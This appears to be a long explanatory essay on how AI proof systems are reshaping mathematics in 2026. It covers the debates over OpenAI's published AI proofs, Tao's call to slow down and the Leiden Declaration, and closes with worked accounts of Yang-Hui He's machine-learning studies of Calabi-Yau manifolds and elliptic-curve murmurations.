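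The company did disclose more than it had in May. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 results and estimated that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also gave statistics on the problems the model attempted, which numbered about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. This largely answers Martin's complaint about unreported failures, since readers can now see that most attempts produced no published result. The model remained closed, though OpenAI says it is working to release it.

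Secrecy makes claims about the AI harder to judge, such as how much people helped it or how close its ideas were to work in its training data, though it doesn't weaken a proof that Lean has checked.

### Proofs faster than people can check them

AGMAI describes a norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. They then usually travel to explain it and answer questions. An AI can now produce a proof for someone who can do none of these things.

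Scientific American reports that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's committee on publishing, says that AI can be extremely useful but that this benefit is getting smaller compared with "the huge mess around it".

Companies are only partly to blame for the flood of AI proofs. OpenAI chose to publish hundreds of papers on one day and could have spaced them out and explained them better. But anyone with a subscription can send an AI proof to a journal, so some of the flood would continue even if every company behaved perfectly. The critics' demands also conflict. If OpenAI opened its model to everyone, as critics of its secrecy suggest it should, editors would probably receive even more proofs.

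OpenAI has promised to improve the writing and citations in future papers, and to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study major AI results. It has not offered to slow down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the disruption at the end of October but said the work must continue, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, sees less of a problem. In the other reply to the medallists that Proofs and Prompts published, he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which no one person can fully understand. A backlog of machine proofs might be useful, because it would force people to decide what is worth understanding. The comparison is only partly convincing, because each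 part of the classification had at least one author who understood it when it was written.

### Who chooses the problems

Critics also complain that companies are deciding what counts as progress. A company that wants to impress the public will prefer famous problems with clear answers. Martin said in the June interview that treating mathematics as a list of neatly stated problems, like a school exam, misses what makes it powerful. Much of the work consists of finding good definitions or noticing that two subjects are related, and this work has no clear completion date for a company to announce.

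This too is mainly an objection to how companies behave. Aaronson's principle that anyone may work on any problem is a good but partial reply. OpenAI doesn't stop mathematicians from working on something else, but money is a more plausible way for it to influence them. In September, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there had criticised the company, according to a Ukrainian report, *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026). If the workshops on AI results come to depend on OpenAI's funding, the company will have some influence over which results mathematicians spend their time on.

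### Credit for other people's work

The most serious accusation concerns the Navier-Stokes problem. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had pressured him not to name a co-author from Anthropic. He also asked whether the company had used his work in Codex, its programming assistant, to produce its own proof. This second point is a suspicion, and outsiders can hardly test it while OpenAI keeps its model and training data private.

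The suspicion could do harm even if it is false. A company that learns of a promising approach can spend tens of millions of dollars on computing to reach the proof before the people who thought of the approach. As Сизов notes, that gives researchers a reason to keep their ideas secret, in a subject where nearly every modern paper is free to read online.

Language models also reuse ideas from the papers they were trained on, often without citing them, and the medallists warn of plagiarism when companies rush to announce solutions. OpenAI's repository has a procedure for correcting papers and citations, which helps, but the people who weren't credited have to notice the omission. This is mostly an objection to how companies behave, since they could do much more to search for earlier work before they publish. Part of the problem is technical, though, because a model may not be able to trace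 an idea to its source.

### The reasons people enter the field

Michael Harris's worry about pleasure is the hardest for a company to address, because it is about AI itself. Barker (2026), in *Mathspocalypse now*, quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, who described the situation as "heartbreaking" for the community. She said mathematicians often pose problems because they "represent interesting journeys". An AI that gives them the answer doesn't provide the journey. When Scholze endorsed the Leiden Declaration, he said that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI, according to The Next Web.

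Gowers has a story that shows what such a journey is like. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wanted to show that the difference between two successive cubes is never itself a cube, so he wrote the differences down, and then the differences between those:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
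| Differences again | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| And again | 6 | 6 | | | |

The third line goes up in equal steps, and the fourth is constant. He found that for any power n, the nth powers leave the constant 1 × 2 × ... × n after n rounds. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when his teachers reached the topic years later, he understood it much better for having played with it.

The story supports the medallists' view that people learn from problems they fail to solve. It also suggests a reply to Michael Harris. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than two hundred years earlier, but the boy didn't know that, and the existing proof took nothing away from him. Nguyen draws a harsher lesson from history, in which technology has made many valuable skills obsolete. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody misses it now that GPS does the job.

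Professionals have more to lose than an eleven-year-old, because they hope to be the first to prove a result. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the best known approximations. OpenAI's model proved it. That evening she texted him that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. But she also imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas, because AI could help check those ideas and carry them out.

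## The case for AI on mathematicians' own terms

Moshkovitz hoped that AI would help people carry out their own ideas. Many mathematicians want something similar, and think AI will be good for their subject if they are the ones who decide what to use it for and how fast to adopt it. Yang-Hui He does not address this option in his argument.

### What counts as success

Terence Tao set out this position in a July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao asked the audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks. Mathematicians could then stop guessing how good the models would get and ask what they wanted from mathematics.

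Tao divides the life of a proof into stages, which Jay (2026), in *不er，咋陶哲轩也成AI减速派了？？*, lists from a later talk:

1. Somebody or something proposes a proof.
2. A program such as Lean checks it.
3. People turn it into an explanation that others can follow.
4. Other mathematicians review and absorb it, until the field accepts it.
5. It enters the textbooks.

Tao said in Philadelphia that AI is already good at proposing and checking. The later stages need people who understand the argument, and sometimes nobody does, not even those who typed the prompts. Tao spoke of proofs with 100,000 lines. A proof that is checked but taken no further is also of little use outside mathematics, because engineers and physicists "want the textbooks" and won't dig through the latest journals. AI companies need the textbooks too. Tao credits much of AI's success in mathematics to the mature theories and definitions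 that people built over centuries.

Yang-Hui He agrees with Tao that a bare verdict isn't enough. In He's picture, priests interpret what the oracle has delivered, and he assumes that they will manage. Tao doubts that this work will happen by itself, because mathematicians have always presented results without explanation and have rarely rewarded anyone for explaining how they reached them.

Two weeks after the congress, Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University went further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Collas (2026) writes that theorems, proofs and counterexamples are only the residue of mathematical work, and that its product is human understanding. He takes the idea from William Thurston, a Fields medallist who compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Such lists are correct, but they were of little interest until Gauss saw a logarithmic pattern in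 one. Universities and funders pay for the residue because they can count it, but nobody has found a way to buy understanding, which each person has to rebuild.

AI can now produce the residue, the proofs themselves, very cheaply. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. Collas estimates that each cost roughly $2,000, excluding failed attempts and the development of the model. He concludes that a machine's proof adds nothing to what mathematicians understand until somebody has worked through it. That is true almost by definition, but calling the proofs "residue" understates their value. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish every theorem that depends on it, whether or not anyone had followed the proof, and Yang-Hui He is right to value that.

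Collas has a better argument against He's division of labour, in which AI finds the answers while people choose the questions and interpret the results. Researchers use what they understand to decide where to look, and they gain new understanding by looking. If machines do all the looking, the people who remain can only label questions as interesting and tidy up proofs. They will gradually get worse at both, because they acquired their judgement by searching for proofs themselves. He can therefore rely less on people to interpret answers as AI gets better at finding them.

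This is a plausible mechanism, but Collas has no data on whether mathematicians' judgement decays in this way, and literary scholars judge plays well without writing any. Collas also describes an effect in the opposite direction. With AI, a doctoral student can find out in an afternoon that she has asked the wrong question, which used to take months. AI's effect on students' judgement therefore depends largely on whether they use it to explore or to skip the exploring.

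Collas and Yang-Hui He have similar views on authorship. Collas thinks being first was never the main thing, since another trained mathematician could have found any given result, but that nobody can take over a person's own progress from confusion to understanding. Yang-Hui He compared mathematics with Bach's music to make the point that existing mathematics loses nothing when a machine proves something new.

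### AI for more than proofs

Jeremy Avigad thinks this whole discussion rests on too narrow a view of AI. In March, in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), he urged colleagues to keep up with the technology and prepare for disruption. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), published on 24 August, he complained that the race to settle famous conjectures with language models was "sucking the air out of the room". He thought even Tao's lecture dealt mostly with how to adapt to machines that prove theorems, as if mathematicians had to look for whatever was left over.

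His own list of uses is much longer and includes libraries of formalized mathematics, neural networks that find patterns in data, and older symbolic programs such as SAT solvers, which work out whether many conditions can all hold at once.

A small puzzle shows what a SAT solver does. The puzzle is to colour the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour, where a and b may be equal. Say 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, 3 must be blue. But 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. So the numbers up to 4 can be coloured this way, but the numbers up to 5 can't. A SAT solver applies this kind of reasoning to problems with millions of conditions, far more efficiently than a language model that reasons in words.

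Yang-Hui He made his name with one of the neglected methods, so he and Avigad are natural allies here, but they disagree about what has happened to these methods. Yang-Hui He now says that language models have absorbed the other ways of using AI, while Avigad attributes the neglect to money. Companies have spent billions of dollars on getting language models to prove theorems, orders of magnitude more than on anything else. Avigad concedes that the other methods have had nowhere near the same success. Perhaps they would have with equal funding, but nobody has tried providing it. Avigad also overstates the choice between language models and the other methods, because a language model that can write programs can set up a SAT solver for a mathematician who has never used one.

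Avigad and He differ more sharply about which outcomes would be bad. In He's worst case, mathematics survives as commentary. Avigad would consider that a defeat, because people value mathematics partly for its help in science and engineering. If scientists and engineers ask AI instead of mathematicians, Avigad expects mathematics to lose much of its legitimacy.

Avigad, who directs an institute that promotes these technologies, draws his optimism partly from history. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote that the abstract style of a new textbook reminded him of a pig rooting up a beautiful garden. He feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century unless somebody stopped the trend, but the trend continued and mathematics flourished. The parallel is encouraging but incomplete. Mathematicians introduced abstraction themselves, over decades, and kept it because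 it solved their problems, whereas AI companies are setting the timetable for the current change.

### Disclosure, credit and review

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposals for taking back some control. It grew out of a conference of about sixty people in Leiden in September 2025. Sixteen of them, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent eight months on the text and published it on 2 June 2026. The sixteen included Michael Harris, the Boston Review essayist, but the newsletter Silicon Reckoner (2026) describes their relations to AI as "extremely varied". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

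The authors start from the premise that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI. Their main requests concern published papers:

- Authors should disclose which tools and how much computing they used.
- People keep the credit for a result and the responsibility for its correctness, and nobody should list an AI as an author.
- Because AI tools cite badly, authors should actively look for the work behind a result, and say so openly when they can't trace it.
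- Results should still go through peer review, which a press release or blog post can't replace. Authors should help reviewers with precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.

They also ask mathematical societies to consider requiring a human description of the central arguments in any AI proof. Companies that work with mathematicians should meet the same standards as everyone else.

Yang-Hui He, who has himself criticised OpenAI's unchecked papers, would accept much of this. But he also says it matters little who proves a theorem, and Alper and colleagues have a good answer to that. Authorship is partly about glory, which mathematicians could learn to live without, but it also tells readers whom to ask when they find a gap in the proof.

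The other disagreement is about speed. Yang-Hui He sees the faster answers AI will bring as a benefit, while Alper and colleagues think that preserving the values of mathematics "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

OpenAI's ten solutions in August were an early test of the declaration. Collas credits the company with publishing them properly. The manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI followed the declaration by not claiming human authorship. But the papers named nobody, not even the people who helped write them. The declaration's drafters wanted a human to be responsible for every result, and seem not to have foreseen a paper that no human claims.

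Collas proposes four questions for any company that announces a result, and the last one is meant to close this gap. The October release does rather poorly on them.

| Collas's question | The October release |
|---|---|
| Is the complete argument public, including the understanding behind it? | The papers are public, but OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only 10 results. |
| Who chose the problem and how to state it, and when? | OpenAI had its model attempt about 4,000 problems. |
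| Who has checked it independently? | OpenAI had not put every proof into Lean, and outside experts had read very few. |
| Is there a named person whom other mathematicians can question? | OpenAI accepts corrections, but no human author stands behind the arguments. |

### Tao's call to slow down

Tao wanted computers in mathematics long before most of his colleagues did. Quanta Magazine reports that he met with incredulity on a 2014 panel of prize-winners when he predicted that hundreds of people would work on one problem and that computers would check the result. A decade later, he compared an OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026 he considered AI ready for regular use, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026).

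In July he still spoke as if mathematicians had time. "We set the rules on what's acceptable or not," he told the congress, and he said outsiders should not. One of his slides, which Collas quotes, warned that without "suitable policy and cultural changes" an era of proof scarcity would give way to one of proof abundance. The Decoder's *ai keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that he expected mathematics to come out stronger if people settled on their goals.

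On 9 September, the day after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement, Willison (2026) quoted a passage in which Tao wrote that companies were mining good open problems in a non-renewable way. Tao said that even a rumour that somebody was working on a problem could now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project had reached its potential. Days later, he said, "There are no rules any more," as Bumiller (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’*.

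He was also worried about more than mathematics. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risk AI poses to humanity. Green (2026) presented the letter on Tao's blog in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* and said people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

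Tao made the call to slow down in a talk at SAIR, an organisation that runs open challenges in AI and science. Jay reported it in Beijing on the afternoon of 6 October, when it was early morning in America, so OpenAI's release that day can hardly have prompted Tao's remarks. Tao called the speed crazy and said there was no reason for it. He asked companies to stop solving mathematical problems, since no world crisis depended on the answers.

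Tao's first reason was what he calls "proof indigestion". AI has made proposing and checking proofs much faster, but explanation, review and textbook writing have hardly sped up. Tao compared this to cars arriving in streets built for pedestrians and carriages, where everyone ended up in a traffic jam. It is also hard to train an AI to have insights, because no program can score them the way Lean scores a proof.

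He also fears that mathematicians will have fewer new ideas. They often find new problems by accident, while they are lost in an old one or filling a gap in a textbook, and an AI that jumps to the answer takes away these chances. Collas tells a story from before AI that supports this. As a young man, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, that people advised one another to stay out of the subject. Within a couple of years the field had emptied, although plenty remained to discover. Fast progress can therefore do damage even when a human makes it, but slowing down isn't the only remedy. In his next subject, Thurston put much of his effort into explaining the ideas and background that other people needed, and the field grew.

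The weakest reason concerns training data. Models learned from mathematics that people had understood and carefully explained, and nobody knows what will happen when they learn from proofs that no one understands. Collas reports that companies have already had to commission explanatory texts from mathematicians, which suggests that such explanations are worth money to them. But models can now also learn without textbooks, by trial and error, using Lean to check their proofs.

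Tao's aims hardly changed between July and October. In both talks he described the same stages of a proof and treated understanding as the goal. But by October he had lost confidence that mathematicians still had the time and power to set the rules, so he turned from advising them to pleading with the companies. 新智元's *陶哲轩博客爆上热搜！25万数学博士面临绝境，必须放缓AI* (2026) finds it surreal that he had recruited volunteers for open-source mathematical AI only the weekend before. But the recruiting fits his plea quite well, because mathematicians can choose the pace of a model they run themselves.

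### Whether mathematicians can set the pace

The events of the autumn tested the whole position. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that on 28 August the company began to train the model that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and that the model's progress surprised the company's own mathematicians.

| Days after training began | What the company did | What mathematicians did |
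|---|---|---|
| 11 | Announced its Navier-Stokes solution | |
| 14 | | Twenty-five Fields medallists published their declaration |
| 24 | Reported over 100 solved problems | Nine mathematicians announced AGMAI |
| 39 | Released papers on 372 problems | |
| 55 | | Thirty-two people met at Harvard to plan for the future |

The Leiden working group took eight months to produce its text. Mathematicians can't control how fast companies produce proofs. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) acknowledged when it introduced itself that it can't make decisions at any company. Jay notes that OpenAI also said from the start that the group would not advise on the company's internal progress in mathematics.

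The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that even the companies are in control. The medallists had written that the outcome depends largely on the people in charge of the technology. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) objects that they gave "no actual argument for that proposition". He finds it unpleasant that fewer economists may soon carry economic reasoning in their heads, but expects AI to bring his subject enormous benefits that nobody can foresee yet. Cowen is right that the medallists only assert their claim, but one company changed mathematics in less than six weeks by applying a new model to famous problems, so such decisions matter at least in the short run.

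Public pressure has some effect on AI companies. Hairer traces the advisory group to OpenAI's response to the medallists' declaration, so the company reacted within ten days. But mathematicians can't count on much sympathy from the public. Jay describes Chinese commenters who asked where Tao had been when AI threatened painters, writers and programmers.

Collas thinks mathematicians have a stronger bargaining position than they realise, because anybody can check a proof without a company's permission. They can also test the models themselves. In an evaluation called First Proof, experts set ten research-level problems and refereed the answers. AI solved seven at publication quality. A company that wants to boast about its model needs such experts to confirm that the problems were hard and the statements correct. Mathematicians therefore have some leverage over what companies can credibly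 claim, though less over what companies do. But OpenAI could check its own proofs in Lean, and its announcements made headlines before many experts had read them.

Mathematicians have far more power over what happens to a proof after it has been checked. They run the journals, write the textbooks, train the students and decide whom to hire. In March, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) called for collective action while the discipline was "being renegotiated". The Harvard meeting in October turned to practical steps. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments change how they evaluate research, reward a wider range of work and put students and early-career mathematicians first.

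Avigad shows why this is overdue. Young people who learned to build formal libraries or tune neural networks had to publish in computer science, and those papers counted for nothing when they applied for jobs in mathematics. Many left for AI companies. Avigad tells his colleagues, in effect, that mathematicians need them more than they need mathematicians. Departments could have kept some of them without any company's permission.

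But better hiring won't stop a company from solving a doctoral student's problem before she does. To prevent that, either every company would have to hold back or mathematicians would need enough resources of their own to make a difference. OpenAI offers a hundred thousand scientists free access, but Collas calls this dependency, since the company can withdraw it at any time. Alper and colleagues want public laboratories and computing that are independent of industry. Collas cites an estimate of $200 million to $500 million for developing each version of a leading model, which then lasts about six months. That is beyond any mathematics department's budget, but a government could pay it.

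## Whether neural networks find new mathematics in data

Yang-Hui He became known for a 2017 neural network that trained in about eight minutes on data physicists and mathematicians had collected over decades. In the interview with Bischoff, he calls this kind of pattern-finding "the first phase" of AI in mathematics. It is his evidence that neural networks can find structure in mathematical data.

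A network can show that structure exists by predicting a quantity much better than chance. It is a bigger achievement if the prediction leads someone to a statement that nobody had thought of. Yang-Hui He's experiment with Calabi-Yau manifolds showed only that structure exists, while his work on elliptic curves led to a new statement.

### Calabi-Yau manifolds as pictures

The Calabi-Yau manifolds in the experiment are sets of points that satisfy one or more polynomial equations. Physicists describe each manifold by a matrix of whole numbers, which records the degrees of its equations. The simplest is the quintic, whose matrix has a single entry, 5, because one equation of degree 5 in five variables defines it. An example is

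x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ + x₅⁵ = 0

Multiplying all five variables by the same number gives the same point, which removes one dimension. The equation removes another, leaving three. Because the variables are complex numbers, each of these dimensions counts as two ordinary ones, which gives the six hidden dimensions that string theory requires.

Two Hodge numbers matter here. Roughly, h¹¹ counts the independent ways to change a manifold's size, and h²¹ counts the independent ways to change its shape. The quintic can only grow or shrink as a whole, so h¹¹ = 1. Its shape depends on the coefficients of the equation, and a general equation of degree 5 in five variables has 126 of them. But 25 of these make no difference, because changing them only rewrites the same manifold in other coordinates. So h²¹ = 126 − 25 = 101. Together the two give the Euler characteristic, a basic number in topology:

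χ = 2(h¹¹ − h²¹) = 2(1 − 101) = −200

In the simplest string models, the number of families of elementary particles is half the absolute value of this number. Physicists observe three families, but the quintic would give 100, so they had good reason to look at other manifolds.

Most Hodge numbers are much harder to find than the quintic's. The Euler characteristic always follows from a simple formula in the matrix entries, but the individual Hodge numbers usually don't. *Machine Learning Calabi-Yau Four-folds* (2020) explains that the known methods need complicated algebraic algorithms except in special cases. Physicists had used a supercomputer at CERN to compile a complete list of 7,890 matrices of this type, and the Hodge numbers were already in the literature.

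Yang-Hui He (2017) used this list as training data in *Deep-Learning the Landscape*. The matrices have at most 12 rows and 15 columns, and he padded the smaller ones with zeros, so each manifold became a grid of 180 numbers between 0 and 5. With a colour for each number, the grid looks like a small picture, and predicting h¹¹ resembles recognising a handwritten digit. The picture was only a visual aid, and a plain list of the 180 numbers worked just as well.

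The network turned a grid into a prediction in four steps:

1. The first layer formed 1,000 different weighted sums of the 180 numbers.
2. An S-shaped function squeezed each sum into the range from 0 to 1.
3. The next layer formed 100 weighted sums of the results, and a similar function squeezed these into the range from −1 to 1.
4. The network added up the 100 numbers. The total, rounded to the nearest whole number, was the prediction for h¹¹.

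Training adjusted about 280,000 weights until the totals matched the known Hodge numbers as well as possible.

| Training data | Test data | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,890 manifolds | The same 7,890 | 7 | 99.91% |
| 4,000 chosen at random | All 7,890 | 184 | 97.7% |

The 99.91% is weak evidence, because a network with 280,000 weights can more or less memorise 7,890 answers. The 97.7% is better evidence, although that test included the 4,000 manifolds the network had trained on. Even if all 184 errors were among the other 3,890, the network would still have got about 95% of those right. Guessing can't explain that, because h¹¹ takes values from 0 to 19 in this list.

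The network did much worse when He tested it beyond its training data. There are 921,497 matrices for the next larger kind of Calabi-Yau manifold, with eight ordinary dimensions. He trained the same type of network on the first 20,000, and it got all but 22 of them right. On the first 30,000 it got 23,521 right, which he reported as 78.4%. But if it still got the same 19,978 training examples right, it was right on only 3,543 of the 10,000 new ones, or about 35%. Unlike a random sample, the first 20,000 may not resemble the manifolds that come next in the list. This matters because He wanted to use such networks on classifications that nobody had finished. *Deep learning complete intersection Calabi-Yau manifolds* (Erbin and Finotello, 2023) reviews the more elaborate networks that came later and includes tests of this kind of extrapolation, such as training on low Hodge numbers and predicting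 high ones.

Some questions were also much harder than others. In a collection of 14,264 string models, 100 examples were enough to predict with 99.9% accuracy whether a certain whole number was positive or negative. A network trained on 8,000 examples predicted whether the number was even or odd with only 67% accuracy. After training on the first 5,000 primes, the network could reproduce only five. He concluded that neural networks are good at algebraic geometry "but not so much with number theory".

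The experiment produced no new mathematics. Physicists already knew the Hodge numbers, and nobody had doubted that the matrix determines them. A short formula for h¹¹ would have been new, but the experiment yielded only a network with 280,000 weights. In his autumn 2026 essay, He asks what the network showed him "by way of new theorems or new ideas", and answers, "I did not know."

### Counting solutions on an elliptic curve

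Yang-Hui He's best-known discovery is in number theory and concerns elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists look for solutions in whole numbers and fractions. This curve has infinitely many, including x = 1/4, y = −5/8. The similar curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two, (0, 0) and (0, −1). A curve with finitely many such solutions has rank 0. Among curves with infinitely many, a higher rank means that solutions are more plentiful. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

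It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainders after division by p. For p = 11, x and y each run from 0 to 10, and a pair is a solution if both sides of the equation leave the same remainder. The table lists the solutions of y² + y = x³ − x.

| x | Remainder of x³ − x | Matching values of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 2, 8 |
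| 3 | 2 | 1, 9 |
| 4 | 5 | none |
| 5 | 10 | none |
| 6 | 1 | 3, 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 2, 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 4, 6 |
| 9 | 5 | none |
| 10 | 0 | 0, 10 |

That makes 16 solutions. Mathematicians add one more, the "point at infinity", so the total, #E₁₁, is 17. They then compare the total with p + 1, which is what one would expect on average, since about half of the x values have two matching y values and the other half have none. The difference is

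a_p = p + 1 − #E_p

Here a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. A negative a_p means that the curve has more solutions than expected.

In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer in Cambridge to compare such counts with the rank. Their conjecture that the a_p determine the rank in a precise way is still one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo primes, and therefore lower a_p. The two curves above fit this pattern. Over the 25 primes below 100, the a_p add up to −14 for y² + y = x³ − x, which has rank 1, and to +31 for the curve of rank 0.

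### How murmurations came to light

In August 2020, Yang-Hui He said in an online talk at the University of Nottingham that he doubted machine learning could find anything new in number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), he later said he hadn't even been using "the right things to look at this". Thomas Oliver, a number theorist in the audience, and Kyu-Hwan Lee of the University of Connecticut began to work with him and suggested training on data such as the a_p.

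By December they had a program that could tell rank 0 from rank 1 with more than 97% accuracy, using the a_p for the first 500 primes. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each a_p by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. This amounts to a single-layer neural network, even simpler than the one from 2017.

Several experts pointed out that the program might be detecting only the root number, a sign attached to each curve that shows whether its rank is even or odd. In *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, He, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore tested it on ranks 0 and 2, which are both even. With 20,000 curves of each rank, its accuracy was 99.6%, so it was detecting something else as well.

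Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why it worked so well. The curves came from an online database, the LMFDB, which lists them by conductor, a whole number that measures how complicated a curve is. Pozdnyakov took the curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000, of which 4,328 had rank 0 and 5,194 had rank 1. For each prime, he averaged a_p over all the curves in each group. When he plotted the averages, he saw two waves. They reminded Oliver of a flock of starlings, so the team called the pattern a murmuration, the word for such a flock.

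He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, a case study of the discovery, write the average as

m(p) = (1 / |S|) × Σ a_p(E)

The sum runs over all curves E in a set S, and |S| is the number of curves in it. The set contains the curves whose conductors lie in a chosen interval and whose ranks are all even or all odd. Curves that share the same a_p for every prime count only once. For conductors from 200 to 400, there are 256 curves of even rank and 190 of odd rank, and the averages include these:

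| Prime p | Average a_p, even rank | Average a_p, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 29 | 0.04 | −0.97 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 67 | −1.65 | 0.32 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

By the rule of thumb, the odd-rank curves, nearly all of which have rank 1, should have lower averages throughout. But at 53 their average is higher by about 3, and by 97 it is lower again.

The wave also has the same shape at every scale, because it depends on the size of the prime relative to the conductor. In the table, the even-rank average changes sign just after 29, so for conductors a hundred times as large, it should do so near 3,000. He and colleagues compared conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000, and 20,000 to 40,000. When they stretched the plots to the same width, the peaks and zero crossings lined up, even though no elliptic curve appeared in more than one plot.

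Andrew Sutherland of MIT, one of the managing editors of the LMFDB, computed a new set of over a billion curves to see whether the waves would also appear in more data, and he found the same shape. He then described the pattern in a letter to two leading experts, Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein, in case they knew the reason for it, but Quanta Magazine reports that they didn't.

### What mathematicians have proved since

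The first proof concerned modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions with number sequences like the a_p. Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, gave an exact formula for the shape of their wave. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but very few modular forms come from elliptic curves, so an average over the whole population needn't hold for those few. Others have proved that murmurations occur in several more families of this kind.

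Elliptic curves themselves are harder. In *Murmurations and Explicit Formulas* (2023), Cowan proposed an explanation based on a classical formula that links the a_p to the zeros of a function similar to Riemann's zeta function. The explanation was not a proof because it left out an error term that nobody knows how to control. Cowan then proved a theorem in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) that depends on several unproved conjectures.

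In *Murmurations for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, Sawin and Sutherland (2025) published the first explicit formula for the wave in a family of elliptic curves. They sorted the curves by height instead of conductor because mathematicians can prove many statistical results for curves sorted by height and almost none for curves sorted by conductor. The height of a curve y² = x³ + Ax + B measures the size of its coefficients and is the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B².

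A simple average over curves of similar height hides the pattern, because such curves can have very different conductors. In Sutherland's example from Quanta Magazine, the curves y² = x³ − 11x + 6 and y² = x³ + 11x + 6 both have height 5,324, but their conductors are 17 and 100,736, so the same prime is at a completely different point of the wave for each curve. Sawin and Sutherland recovered the pattern by averaging first over primes in a fixed proportion to each curve's own conductor, and then over the curves.

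Their formula agrees well with the data for heights up to 2²⁸, about 268 million, but it is a conjecture. They proved a similar theorem in which whole numbers without small prime factors take the place of primes. They write that going from these numbers to primes "seems very difficult", and they call the prospects for the original ordering by conductor "grim".

As of November 2026, nobody had yet proved an explicit murmuration formula for elliptic curves, as Kumar (2026) notes in *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*. Kumar, a Princeton undergraduate whom Sawin advised, showed that a related theorem, which averages over all whole numbers instead of primes, also holds over much shorter ranges. The paper includes a declaration that Kumar wrote it without AI, in a year when AI settled much more famous questions.

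### How much of the discovery was the machine's

The discoverers give people most of the credit. He and colleagues write that the decisive step was choosing carefully how to represent the data and what to average over, rather than training a complex model. Some of these choices were lucky. If the database had listed the curves in another order, Pozdnyakov might never have grouped them by conductor, and the waves don't appear without that grouping. Experts usually rescale the a_p to make different primes comparable. Quanta Magazine quotes Oliver as saying that Pozdnyakov, who was inexperienced, didn't do this, "so the oscillations were very big and visible."

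More powerful methods might not have done better. Convolutional networks, which people often use for images, do detect murmurations. But their output mostly reflects a tool that number theorists already used to estimate ranks, weighted sums of the a_p called Mestre–Nagao sums. The American research institute IAIFI describes a study in which mathematicians and physicists found both patterns in a network that predicts ranks, in proportions that shifted during training. So people may miss a new pattern that a network uses because a familiar one hides it.

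At a workshop in 2023, experts remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted murmurations in their data from the 1950s. Finding them only requires computing an average. Machine learning gave mathematicians a reason to compute it, because the program predicted ranks with an accuracy no one could explain.

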